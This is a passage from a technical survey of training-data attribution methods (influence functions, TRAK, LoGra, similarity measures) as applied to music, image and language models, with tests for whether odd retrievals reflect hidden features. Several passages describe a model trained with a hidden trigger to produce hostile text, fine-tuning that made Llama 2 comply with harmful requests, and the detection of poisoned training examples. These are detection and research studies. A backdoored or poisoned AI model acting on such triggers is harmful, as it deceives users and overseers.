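| Similarity according to MERT, an audio network | 0.016 |
| Similarity according to CLAP, another audio network | 0.014 |
| Random scores | 0.004 |

This test puts similarity at a disadvantage because it adds up the scores of all the excerpts in a large random subset. A measure that picked out the ten most influential excerpts but gave no information about the other 27,990 would still score near zero. The few excerpts with the highest LoGra scores were in fact much more similar to the generated pieces than the rest.

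The training excerpts with the most negative influence were also more similar than average to the generated ones. This pattern was clearest with MERT and also appeared in a listening study. Fifteen students rated the similarity of pairs of generated and training excerpts from 1 to 5, and pairs from both ends of the influence ranking tended to sound more alike than those from the middle.

The product for a single layer may explain why a similar recording can be harmful. Suppose a training piece and a generated piece share a run of notes and then continue differently. Their similar activations make the product large in magnitude. But training on one raises the probability of the wrong next note for the other, so their errors point in opposite directions and the product is negative. Two pieces with nothing in common have dissimilar activations, so their product stays near zero.

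Deng and colleagues also removed excerpts that had high influence but low similarity. After retraining, the model predicted a generated piece less well than when they removed random excerpts. Dissimilar recordings can therefore have real influence. However, the comparison doesn't show whether removing these excerpts affected that piece more than it would have affected others.

### Examples that rank high for every output

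Global influence is a training example's tendency to rank high for almost every target output. Earlier studies cited by Han and colleagues attribute it to large gradients, which are typical of outliers and of examples the model predicts badly. Suppose two targets have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1):

| Training gradient | Product with target 1 | Product with target 2 | Cosine with target 1 | Cosine with target 2 |
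|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C: (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The unnormalized dot product ranks C first for both targets, even though A and B point in exactly the same directions as the first and second targets, respectively. Cosine similarity ranks A first for the first target and B first for the second.

Dividing out the lengths doesn't help if the targets share a component. If a third coordinate is added so that the targets become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), a training example with gradient (0, 0, 1) has a cosine of 0.89 with both. A reaches only 0.45 with the first target, and B only 0.45 with the second. The new example therefore ranks first for both targets, even though its gradient is shorter than A's or B's.

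### Three parts of a score

Han and colleagues measured how much of a score is global. They fine-tuned four music generators, two sizes each of MusicGen and InspireMusic, on 30,000 ten-second segments. Each model then generated 480 pieces, five from each of 96 text prompts. For each piece $t$, they rescaled the scores of all the training segments to have mean 0 and variance 1, and split the score $z_{it}$ of each segment $i$ into three parts:

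$$z_{it}=\text{global}_{i}+\text{group}_{ik}+\text{specific}_{it}.$$

The global part is the segment's average score over all 480 pieces. After subtracting it, Han and colleagues grouped pieces with similar patterns of remaining scores into 12 clusters. The group part is the segment's average remaining score over the piece's cluster $k$, and the specific part is the rest of the score. For example, if a segment scores 3 on a piece and averages 2 over that piece's cluster and 1.5 over all pieces, its global part is 1.5, its group part is 0.5 and its specific part is 1.

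The table gives the share of the total variance in each of the first two parts, as a range over the four models.

| Method | Global | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient product | 10.6–40.3% | 11.3–21.2% |
| Cosine similarity | 10.6–40.1% | 11.3–20.9% |
| TracIn | 13.5–65.1% | 12.8–23.9% |
| LoGra | 5.9–13.4% | 7.0–10.1% |
| TRAK | 2.3–4.2% | 3.2–4.8% |
| Random scores | 0.2% | 2% |

Using cosine similarity hardly changed the global share, so large gradients were not the main cause here. For every method except TracIn, the correlation between a segment's gradient length and its global part was at most 0.18 in absolute value. The global part correlated more with how well a segment's gradient aligned with the average direction of the generated pieces' gradients. This is nearly true by definition for the plain product and cosine similarity, but the methods that reweight the product using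 the training gradients also showed correlations of 0.29 to 0.71.

This differs from Chang and colleagues' result on web text, where dividing out gradient lengths removed many irrelevant passages. The music segments all lasted ten seconds, so their gradients may have varied less in length than those of web passages. The curvature correction in LoGra and TRAK gives less weight to directions in which the training gradients vary a lot. If the shared direction is one of these, that would explain the two methods' smaller global shares. In the smaller MusicGen model, reducing TRAK's damping from 1 to 0.01 lowered the global share from 3.2% to 1.9%.

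### Removing the segments behind each part

Han and colleagues tested whether the parts correspond to real influence. For each part, they removed the 3,000 segments that scored highest on it, fine-tuned the model again, and compared the result with a model fine-tuned after removing 3,000 random segments. For the global part, they measured the extra fall in the log-likelihood of all the pieces. For the group part, they measured how much further log-likelihood fell for the chosen cluster than for the other clusters. For the specific part, they compared the five pieces from one prompt with pieces from other prompts in the same cluster. The table shows the falls in thousandths per token.

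| Part | MusicGen small, plain product | MusicGen small, TRAK | InspireMusic 1.5B, plain product | InspireMusic 1.5B, TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 1.79 | 3.42 | 11.66 | 18.84 |
| Group | 1.15 | 3.13 | 7.46 | 9.98 |
| Specific | 5.89 | 7.23 | 9.83 | 11.80 |

The effects are small. A fall of 5.89 thousandths makes each token about 0.6% less probable on average. But all three parts had an effect in all four models, so global influence is not just an artifact of the scoring. A part's share of the variance also does not indicate its importance. In the small MusicGen model, TRAK's global share was less than a third of the plain product's, but removing the segments TRAK identified had almost twice the effect of removing those the plain product identified.

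The clusters behind the group part are harder to interpret. Two pieces in the same cluster had the same genre at most 20.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% by chance. For clusters based on timbre, the maximum was 28.4%, against 11.7% by chance. These figures suggest that the clusters are weakly related to genre and audio features, although Han and colleagues conclude that there is no relation. They did not identify what else the pieces in a cluster have in common.

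### How alike the rankings are

In an earlier paper, Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, looked for a way to detect unreliable scores without retraining. Their main measure is the average size of the correlation between the scores for two different outputs. With $T$ outputs and a correlation of $C_{jk}$ between the scores for outputs $j$ and $k$,

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{T(T-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}|C_{jk}|.$$

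A value near 1 means the method ranks the training data in almost the same order, or exactly in reverse, whatever the output. This measure is closely related to the global share in the three-part split, which averages the same correlations but keeps their signs and includes each output's correlation with itself.

They tested the measure on a piano-music generator for which other researchers had already compared attribution scores with retraining.

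| Method | $\kappa$ | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.022 | 0.318 |
| TracIn | 0.106 | 0.149 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.123 | 0.112 |
| Plain gradient product | 0.129 | 0.089 |

The methods whose rankings varied most between outputs were also the most accurate. The paper reports the same order for all four diagnostics, but its figures show it for only two, $\kappa$ and the share of the scores' total size that a single shared pattern explains. With four methods, any one measure has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the accuracy order by luck. A low $\kappa$ also isn't enough to show that a method is accurate, because random scores have a low $\kappa$ too.

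The next experiment used an audio generator with three stages, called semantic, coarse and fine. It measured how similar the 300 highest-ranked tracks for each output were to one another in rhythm, harmony and timbre. The table gives the results in standard deviations above or below random groups of 300 tracks.

| Method and stage | $\kappa$ | Rhythm | Harmony | Timbre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactGraSS (similar to LoGra), semantic | 0.012 | +1.08 | −0.83 | +2.47 |
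| LoGra, semantic | 0.013 | +0.96 | −1.53 | +1.41 |
| LoGra, coarse | 0.049 | −0.38 | −3.04 | +1.23 |
| Cosine similarity, coarse | 0.997 | −2.81 | +8.56 | +29.56 |

In the last row, the method retrieved nearly the same tracks for all 7,148 outputs, so its high timbre figure is misleading. Subtracting the dominant shared pattern from the scores lowered that figure to −7.57. In the first three rows, the rankings did depend on the output, and the top tracks were more alike than usual in timbre and less alike in harmony. A listener might notice a connection among these tracks in the sound of the instruments but would find none in the chords.

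This measure compares the retrieved tracks with one another, not with the generated piece, so it can suggest what the tracks have in common but not whether the piece shares it.

### Resemblance in generated images

In image generators, influential training images tend to look more like the output. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) applied TRAK to diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it, and scored the training images separately at different steps. Images with positive influence tended to resemble the final picture throughout, while those with negative influence differed from it at early steps, for example in subject, background or colour, but resembled it towards the end.

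In one case, a model generated an image of a horse over 1,000 steps, numbered down to zero. The probability that the result would be a horse rose sharply between steps 650 and 500. Positively influential images began to show horses around step 575, and negatively influential ones did so only after step 500. Georgiev and colleagues reason that the picture was by then certain to become a horse, so the negative images could only make undecided details, such as its colour, less likely. As in music, a training example can have a negative influence because it resembles the output closely but differs in some details.

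TRAK identified influential training images better than resemblance did. Georgiev and colleagues removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 images that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. This changed the generated images more than removing the same number of lookalikes, chosen either by comparing pixels or with CLIP, a network that compares the content of images.

In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) adjusted a model to make it worse at reproducing a generated image, then checked which training images it had also become worse at reproducing. A single small adjustment of this kind gives nearly the same score as an influence function that uses the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. For a picture of skiers, the method found training images with similar poses and numbers of skiers. But they adjusted only weights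 that connect the text prompt to the picture, which may have favoured content that captions describe.

Two images can also share small areas without looking alike as a whole. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, start from a formula for an ideal denoiser that sees only a small patch at a time. At each point it averages over all patches of the training images, and gives a training patch $u$ a weight proportional to

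$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\sqrt{\alpha}\,u\rVert^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

where $x$ is the noisy patch of the image and $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. Adding up these weights for each training image gives an attribution score without using the model at all. Zhao and colleagues report that these scores come close to gradient-based methods in predicting the effects of retraining.

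So a photograph of a ship might influence a picture of a bird because both contain the same patch of grey sky. The patch is visible, but a person comparing the subjects would overlook it. The finding also suggests that Deng and colleagues' similarity measures may have been too coarse. Their MERT score, for example, averaged each excerpt over its whole length before comparing it with another, so a brief shared passage would have had little effect on the score.

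### When the loss gradient is a poor choice

Some odd-looking retrievals may result from comparing the wrong gradients. A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise $\epsilon$ that someone has added to an image. If its prediction is $\epsilon_\theta$, the training loss is $\lVert\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon\rVert^2$, averaged over many samples of noise. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* compares the gradient of this loss with that of $\lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$, which ignores the correct answer:

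$$2(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)^{\top}\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\,\epsilon_\theta^{\top}\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta.$$

The second worked better, although there is no theoretical reason to prefer it. The table shows the rank correlation, for generated images, between predicted and actual changes in the training loss after retraining.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Paintings in two styles |
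|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| CLIP similarity | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Plain product of loss gradients | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| TRAK with the loss gradient | 10.3% | 20.0% |
| TRAK with the gradient of $\lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$ | 16.1% | 26.5% |

The paper suggests that the loss gradient retains less of the information in $\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta$, which both formulas contain. This may be because a well-trained model's error, $\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon$, is small and mostly random, so multiplying by it obscures that information. A further experiment on two classes of CIFAR-10 replaced the error with different mixtures of $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon$. The mixture that corresponds to the training loss performed worst, worse even than the added noise $\epsilon$ alone.

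On CIFAR-10, the plain dot product of loss gradients predicted the results of retraining no better than pixel similarity did. If a training image that looks unrelated ranks high by this measure, that is therefore weak evidence that it influenced the model, and even weaker evidence of a hidden feature.

### Dissimilar retrievals without a hidden feature

A globally influential training example needn't share anything distinctive with the target. If a drum loop ranks near the top for every piece a model generates, we learn nothing about a piano ballad from the loop's high rank for it. The gradient direction they share could still reflect a pattern nobody hears, such as a trace of how the software compresses sound. But everything the model generates would have that pattern, and comparing the loop with the ballad wouldn't reveal it.

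Other retrieved examples resemble the output in ways people can perceive but tend to overlook, such as a similar timbre or a shared patch of sky. Still others are errors, which are more likely if the method barely predicts the effects of retraining.

The specific part of a score is the best place to look for a hidden feature that connects one training example with one output. But estimation error that differs from output to output also ends up there, so a large specific share is not evidence of such a feature. Purely random scores would be about 98% specific in Han and colleagues' split.

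Han and colleagues' removal tests show that the specific part isn't all error. But each test removed 3,000 segments at once and measured the effect on five pieces that shared a text prompt, without separating the segments that sounded like the target from those that did not. The influence could therefore have come from audible similarities, the words in the prompt or patterns no listener would notice.

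The specific part also depends on how the researcher defines the groups. When Han and colleagues grouped the pieces by genre instead of by their scores, 20% to 57% of the 50 segments with the highest specific scores changed, depending on the method and model.

### Paying creators

If a royalty scheme used raw scores, part of every payment would go to the same globally influential recordings, whatever the user had generated. Contributors could also exploit such a scheme, because the invisible changes that Wang, Deng and colleagues tested earned extra credit largely by enlarging gradients. Han and colleagues suggest that the global part of the score is more like a general fee for using copyrighted music in training than a royalty on a particular piece. A payment based on the specific part would depend on how the groups were chosen, and there is no agreed rule for choosing them.

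The concentration of payments also depends on the payment rule. Deng and colleagues simulated payments for their 500 generated pieces. If only the top-ranked excerpt for each piece were paid, the best-paid 1% of the 28,000 excerpts would receive 59.6% of the money. If the top 500 excerpts for each piece shared its payment equally, the best-paid 1% would receive 2.6%. The 59.6% figure mostly reflects the rule, not global influence. It implies that 482 different excerpts ranked first, so hardly any ranked first for more than one piece.

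Copyright law usually tests whether two works are similar, which is a reasonable way to find copies. Deng and colleagues argue that relying on similarity would leave out creators whose work shaped the output without resembling it, and their removal test supports this. But if the reason for the payments is inaudible, a musician who receives nothing can't check the decision by listening. Even a correct score might reflect a recording's background hiss, and people may disagree about whether that deserves a composer's royalty.

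In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues, most of whom work for the music-AI company Neutune, consider influence estimates too unreliable to base royalties on. Their system generates each instrumental part from registered recordings supplied by the user and logs which ones it used. When they replaced the recording meant to set the timbre, the output's similarity to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, about the same as for a part originally generated from that recording. They also searched 994 generated parts for copied training music. Their detector flagged 59, and listeners judged that only one of these substantially reproduced a recording whose owner was missing from the log.

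This kind of record shows who should be paid for the recordings a user chose. It doesn't measure what the generator learned from the rest of its training data, which would still need a general licence or a reliable way to estimate influence.

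## Tests that separate hidden features from other explanations

A strange training example at the top of a ranking needs explaining only if it influenced the output. Retraining without the example is the most direct way to find out, but the results are noisy. If the example did influence the output, the investigator still has to work out what connects the two.

### Removal and retraining

Write $\theta(D,s)$ for the parameters that come from training on dataset $D$ with random seed $s$, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. In that run, the influence of example $z$ on target $z'$ is

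$$L(z',\theta(D\setminus z,s))-L(z',\theta(D,s)).$$

A positive value means that $z$ helped. In a large dataset, however, one example may change the loss by much less than the training process does. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, showed this with a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. For each of two test photographs, they left out the 50 training images with the highest influence scores one at a time, each time continuing training for two more passes through the data. The measured effects barely correlated with the scores. With nothing removed, two extra passes lowered the loss on one test photograph by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066, so ordinary training could easily obscure the effect of a single image.

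Averaging over many runs helps, but it can be very expensive. Suppose the target's loss varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and removing an example changes it by $\delta$ on average. If we train $m$ models with the example and $m$ without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. For the effect to be twice that size, we need

$$m=\frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

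With $\sigma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.001$, we need 80,000 models of each kind. If we remove 100 such examples together and their effects add up, 8 models of each kind are enough. Basu and colleagues also recommend testing groups of examples.

Using the same seed with and without the example removes some noise, but the result may apply only to that seed. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained a small network on 1,000 handwritten 0s and 1s and measured the effect of leaving out each one. They repeated this with different starting weights, data orders and batch sizes, and tested several attribution methods the same way. The table shows how well the values correlated between runs.

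| Method | Different starting weights | Different data order | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual removal and retraining | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Influence function | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracIn | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Plain gradient product | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The task was easy and the digits were probably redundant, so most single examples may have had almost no average effect, leaving mainly noise. The high figures for cosine similarity don't mean it is more accurate. K and Søgaard found that it and the plain product were among the worst methods at detecting poisoned examples, which are altered to corrupt a model. They recommend averaging scores over many states of the model, which improved detection.

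They also point out that removing one example at a time can miss the effect of a pattern that several examples share. If two training points hold a classifier's boundary in place, removing either one changes little, but removing both moves the boundary. A hidden feature that occurs in hundreds of images could therefore have a large effect even if no single image does.

### The linear datamodeling score

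The linear datamodeling score checks a whole set of attribution scores against retraining. Researchers draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, often half of it each time, and train a model on each. Let $f_j$ measure how well the $j$th model predicts the target, and let $\tau_i$ be the attribution score of example $i$. The predicted result for a subset is the sum of its examples' scores, and the linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between actual and predicted results:

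$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big((f_1,\dots,f_m),\ \big(\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_1}\tau_i,\dots,\sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i\big)\Big).$$

A value of 1 means that the attribution scores rank the subsets correctly, and 0 means that the scores are unrelated to the results. Deng and colleagues used this kind of correlation to compare attribution methods for music.

A high correlation between predicted and true sums over random subsets of the training data is weak evidence that the top-ranked example is right. Suppose 9,999 of 10,000 training examples have correct scores of size 1, and one strange example ranks first with a score of 10 but has no real influence. In random halves of the data, the strange example accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the predicted sums, so the ordinary correlation would still be about 0.995.

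About half of these retrained models trained on the strange example, so we can test its effect more directly by comparing their average loss on the target with that of the other half. But the models' training subsets also differ in thousands of other examples, which adds noise, so detecting a small effect again requires many models.

### Errors in the estimates

Basu and colleagues also tested influence functions on a dataset of flower measurements, using networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They compared the influence scores with the results of retraining. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the scores also became less accurate as they added layers.

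For the handwritten digit with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 in a network with about 2,600 parameters but 0.22 in a ResNet-50. Even in the small network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, so a method's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is right about a particular target. Results for larger networks also varied, with a 13-layer network reaching 0.63 for its highest-loss image on CIFAR-10.

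Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found mismatches in language models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful requests with compliant answers, mixed with 230 harmless examples. The model's rate of compliance with harmful test requests rose from 0.24% to about 90%. After fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, the rate was 0.48%, so the harmful examples as a group were responsible for the increase.

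The three influence methods tested ranked a harmful example first at most 7.3% of the time. A simple comparison of the model's internal activations did so 97.7% of the time. For the model's explanation of how to commit insider trading, one influence method ranked a list of ways to recycle paper first, and the other two ranked an explanation of linear regression first.

Li and colleagues attribute the scores' failure to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the fact that parameters can change without changing the model's behaviour. Their test is limited because it counts every harmless example as a mistake. The recycling answer and the insider-trading answer are both numbered lists, and the gradient of an answer reflects its layout as well as its compliance. The recycling example may have influenced how the model wrote its answer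 without influencing whether it complied. The scores did not identify the cause of the compliance, but only retraining could show whether the recycling example had any effect on the answer.

### Influence on a distribution of models

If every training run gives a different model, we can ask how an example changes the whole range of likely models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define influence in this way. Let $\mu_D$ be the distribution of some measurement, such as the loss on the target, over training runs on dataset $D$. The distributional influence of $z$ is

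$$\Delta(\mu_D,\ \mu_{D\setminus z}),$$

where $\Delta$ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. If $\Delta$ compares only the averages, this is the usual influence averaged over runs. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, also registers a change in spread. For two bell curves with means $a$ and $b$ and standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, its square is

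$$W_2^2=(a-b)^2+(\sigma_a-\sigma_b)^2.$$

If removing an example leaves the average loss unchanged but raises the standard deviation of the loss from 0.1 to 0.5, the example's influence on the average is 0 and its Wasserstein influence is 0.4.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues fitted curves to a small artificial dataset and found that removing one data point barely changed the average prediction at a chosen position but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They also found handwritten digits with similar effects and confirmed those effects by retraining. An investigator who looked only at averages could dismiss such an example as an estimation error.

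Mlodozeniec and colleagues also answer part of the theoretical objection to influence functions. The usual derivation assumes a single best set of parameters, which neural networks don't have. The researchers start instead from unrolled differentiation, which tracks how a small change in an example's weight would alter every step of training. They prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of this calculation after long training, even if the loss has many minima. This explains why influence functions can work in deep networks, but it doesn't make the curvature estimates accurate or a tiny effect easier to measure.

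### Reweighting and rewriting

Even a ranking full of sensible examples may fail a removal test. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four language models on 64,000 instructions with responses, and used influence functions to rank these examples by how much they encouraged or discouraged abstention on 300 target questions. They took 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) from each end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight or replaced their responses, then retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

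Deleting or reweighting the examples did not reliably work better than doing the same to random ones, and sometimes changed abstention in the wrong direction. Trying other weights or groups of 800 or 3,200 examples did not help. Replacing the responses with short refusals had a much larger effect. The table shows how often each model abstained when it should have.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Encouraging" examples rewritten | "Discouraging" examples rewritten |
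|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the responses to encourage answering had the opposite effect. Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions had found useful places to intervene, even though reweighting the original examples had little effect.

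The rewriting result could mislead someone investigating a strange example. A new response changes the example's gradient and teaches the model something new, so a large effect doesn't show that the original example had one. Many of the selected prompts were also visibly related to the target. One asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and it is easy to see why refusing that request would teach abstention better than refusing to answer a random question.

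Deletion had a weak effect in Luo and colleagues' experiments, but in Dai and colleagues' experiments on grammar, removing influential sentences clearly lowered accuracy. Both teams removed 2.5% of the data, so the amount removed doesn't explain the difference. Dai and colleagues trained small models from scratch, while Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models already trained on vast amounts of text. Those models may have had many other sources for the same behaviour. If so, removing an example with a relevant feature, visible or hidden, could make no measurable difference.

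### Which part of a training image matters

Suppose retraining confirms that a group of strange images influenced the target. Training feature attribution tries to find the part of each training image that was responsible. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, start with an attribution score $S(z,z')$, for which they use cosine similarity. They then calculate how the score would change with each pixel $x$ of the training image:

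$$\nabla_x S(z,z').$$

These values, plotted as an image, form a map that depends on the target. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map highlighted whichever one the target showed.

In another experiment, they added a red square to the corner of every training photograph of a sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network learned to rely on the square and misclassified many sheep without it as cows. For one of these mistakes, a standard method for finding the important parts of the test image highlighted the sheep, while the map of the most influential training image highlighted the red square. The test photograph had no red square, so the part of a training image that matters does not have to appear in the test image.

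Bacha and George tested the maps on CIFAR-10 by keeping only some of a training image's pixels and taking one extra training step on the result. When they kept the 20% of pixels with the highest map values, the loss on the target fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20%, it rose by 0.083. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels, and at 70% it was no longer statistically clear. Like Chang and colleagues' test, this measures influence only at the end of training.

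In a simple linear model, they divide an example's influence exactly among its features by multiplying each feature's value by the score's sensitivity to it, but their maps for deep networks show only the sensitivity. In the earlier worked example, training example B is $(0,1,0.5)$. With the full curvature correction and the error held at 1, the score's sensitivity to B's three coordinates is $(1,0,5)$, while their contributions are $(0,0,2.5)$. The sensitivity map highlights the first coordinate even though its value in B is 0.

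This method can locate a feature nobody has a name for, if the feature sits in one part of the image. A faint pattern spread over the whole image would give a diffuse map that is hard to distinguish from noise. Bacha and George also averaged each map over many noisy copies of the image to make the map clearer, which may blur such patterns. They chose cosine similarity partly because it had passed tests of whether its top examples make sense to people, so their examples are a poor sample of strange retrievals.

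### Influence on internal directions

In a language model, a single answer mixes many properties, including subject, tone and layout. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a direction in the model's activations that represents one property. Let $a(x')$ be the activations at some layer for the target input $x'$, and let $v$ be the direction. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means training on $z$ strengthens the property, the influence is

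$$-\nabla_\theta\big(v^{\top}a(x')\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets. In each, half the examples were harmless and half were bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples by their influence on a direction for "evil" behaviour, then retrained the model without the top-ranked ones. This made the model's behaviour much less malicious, and it worked better than ranking by ordinary influence functions.

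Kowal and colleagues also grouped the training examples by topic. When the model gave violent advice about revenge, the groups ranked highest by ordinary influence were about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while those ranked highest by Concept Influence were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The researchers regard the first set as superficial matches, because the answer mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. This is almost the reverse of the original puzzle, because the strange-looking topics came from visible wording in the answer.

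If the investigator chooses the direction by collecting examples of a known trait, the method can't reveal a property that nobody has thought of, and it discards any hidden influence on other aspects of the answer. A separate experiment didn't rely on a known trait. Kowal and colleagues trained a model with 33 million parameters to produce hostile text whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. They then compared the model's internal features before and after this training and selected the new ones, without using any information about the trigger. Ranking the data by influence on these features separated the examples with the trigger from the harmless ones with an average precision of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking.

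Concept Influence can therefore start from an unnamed feature. But this test needed a version of the model from before the training in question, and the feature it found corresponded to plain text. It is unknown whether the method would work for a subtle pattern, like the one in number lists written by a teacher model with a preference for owls.

### Influence through numbered features

Sparse autoencoders offer a more general supply of unnamed features, because they find thousands of them and give each one only a number. Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, insert a sparse autoencoder into a middle layer and divide each training example's influence among these features. Let $r_j$ be the strength of feature $j$ in the training example, and let $I$ be the influence score as a function of all the strengths. The feature's share is approximately

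$$r_j\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial r_j}.$$

A feature absent from the example gets no credit, whereas it can in a map that shows only sensitivity. Yu and colleagues then trace the important features back to the words that activated them. An investigator can look up all the other texts that activate a feature, such as feature 1338, before deciding whether it has a meaning.

Researchers tested the method on two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that answered multiple-choice questions. For each question, the researchers switched off the features with the highest influence scores. Switching off 50 to 100 of them made the correct answer much less likely and changed many predictions. Switching off features chosen at random, by strength, or by how often they were active had a smaller effect. This shows that the models used the high-scoring features when answering, but not that they learned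 to use them from the training examples in question. Showing that would require retraining the models.

Of the three approaches, this is the best suited to features people can't name, but it could miss them in several ways. To save computation, Yu and colleagues first discard 90% to 99% of the training examples using the plain gradient product. This could remove an example that ranks high only after the curvature correction, as one with a rare hidden pattern might. The autoencoder also keeps only the strongest features of each text, so it may drop a faint one. The calculation divides the training example into features but doesn't do the same for the target, so the investigator has to check separately whether the target activates the same feature. The target won't activate it if the influence comes from overlapping features (superposition).

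### Checks for one strange retrieval

No published study appears to have taken a single strange retrieval through all the tests that would support a hidden feature. Consider the red truck that ranked first for a blue car in Utrera and colleagues' standard network. These checks would narrow down the explanation:

1. Train the network again with several seeds and recompute the scores. If the truck ranks high only once, the cause is probably noise or a quirk of that run. If it keeps ranking high, random error becomes less likely, but a method can also make the same mistake every time, as the stability of cosine similarity suggests.
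2. Subtract the truck's average score over many other targets. If it then drops down the ranking, it has global influence, and there's no reason to look for a special connection with this car. If it stays near the top, something about this pair of images still needs explaining.
3. Retrain without the truck and other strange images that rank high for the same car. Compare the result with removing equally large groups of random images and of ordinary lookalikes, using enough runs to detect the effect that the scores predict. No effect suggests estimation error or other images that teach the same thing. Removing the whole group along with similar images would help to tell these apart. A clear effect establishes influence, but not what carried it.
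4. Look for partial cues, such as a similar background, camera angle or texture of paint. Count how often they occur in random images too. If a cue is much more common in the strange group, and removing only the images with that cue accounts for most of the effect, the explanation is indirect relevance. If no cue stands out, a hidden feature becomes more plausible.
5. Change the suspected feature while keeping the appearance fixed, and retrain. The altered images should give the network the same loss as before, because a larger error alone can increase influence. If the effect on the car disappears, but random changes of the same size leave it intact, that is strong evidence for the feature. If it survives, the suspected feature was not the main cause. The reverse test, adding the feature to ordinary images, should increase their influence.
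6. Repeat the ranking in an adversarially trained network. If the truck still ranks high, a non-robust feature is an unlikely explanation. If it drops, the result fits a non-robust feature, but adversarial training also makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture. Networks that become robust without adversarial training, such as Ganz and colleagues', would provide a useful second comparison.

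The fifth check is the most informative and the hardest, because it requires a way to isolate the feature. Ilyas and colleagues did something similar for a whole dataset in their control experiment. For text, an investigator can keep the meaning fixed and change the punctuation or layout. For number lists, the investigator can shuffle the numbers within each answer.

The sixth check has no standard counterpart for language models. Repeating the experiment with a different base model would at least help show whether the pattern exists in the text itself or only relative to one model.

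### What would count against a hidden feature

It is tempting to look at the red truck and conclude that it must share a hidden feature with the car. In one sense this is always true. Let $g(z)$ be the loss gradient of any example, and define a feature by

$$\phi(z)=g(z')^{\top}H^{-1}g(z).$$

The feature $\phi$ is just the influence score for the target $z'$, so every top-ranked training example has a high value of $\phi$. The target has a positive value too, as long as its gradient isn't zero and the curvature is positive in every direction. We can therefore always find a "feature" that the target and a top-ranked example share, even if the score is wrong and the example had no effect on the model. We learn nothing from this shared feature except that the example ranked high.

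Some example will also rank first in any list. If the scores for a million training examples were random draws from a bell curve, we would expect the highest to be almost five standard deviations above the average. The example with that score would look exceptional even though nothing connected it to the target.

We need experiments to distinguish hidden features from other explanations, just as we do to answer Nakkiran's objection to the definition of non-robust features. A claim about a hidden feature is testable if it specifies a pattern we can measure in other examples and predicts what will happen if we remove it. Investigators should test the pattern on examples they did not use to find it. If we try 1,000 meaningless features and accept any that pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate, about 50 will pass by chance.

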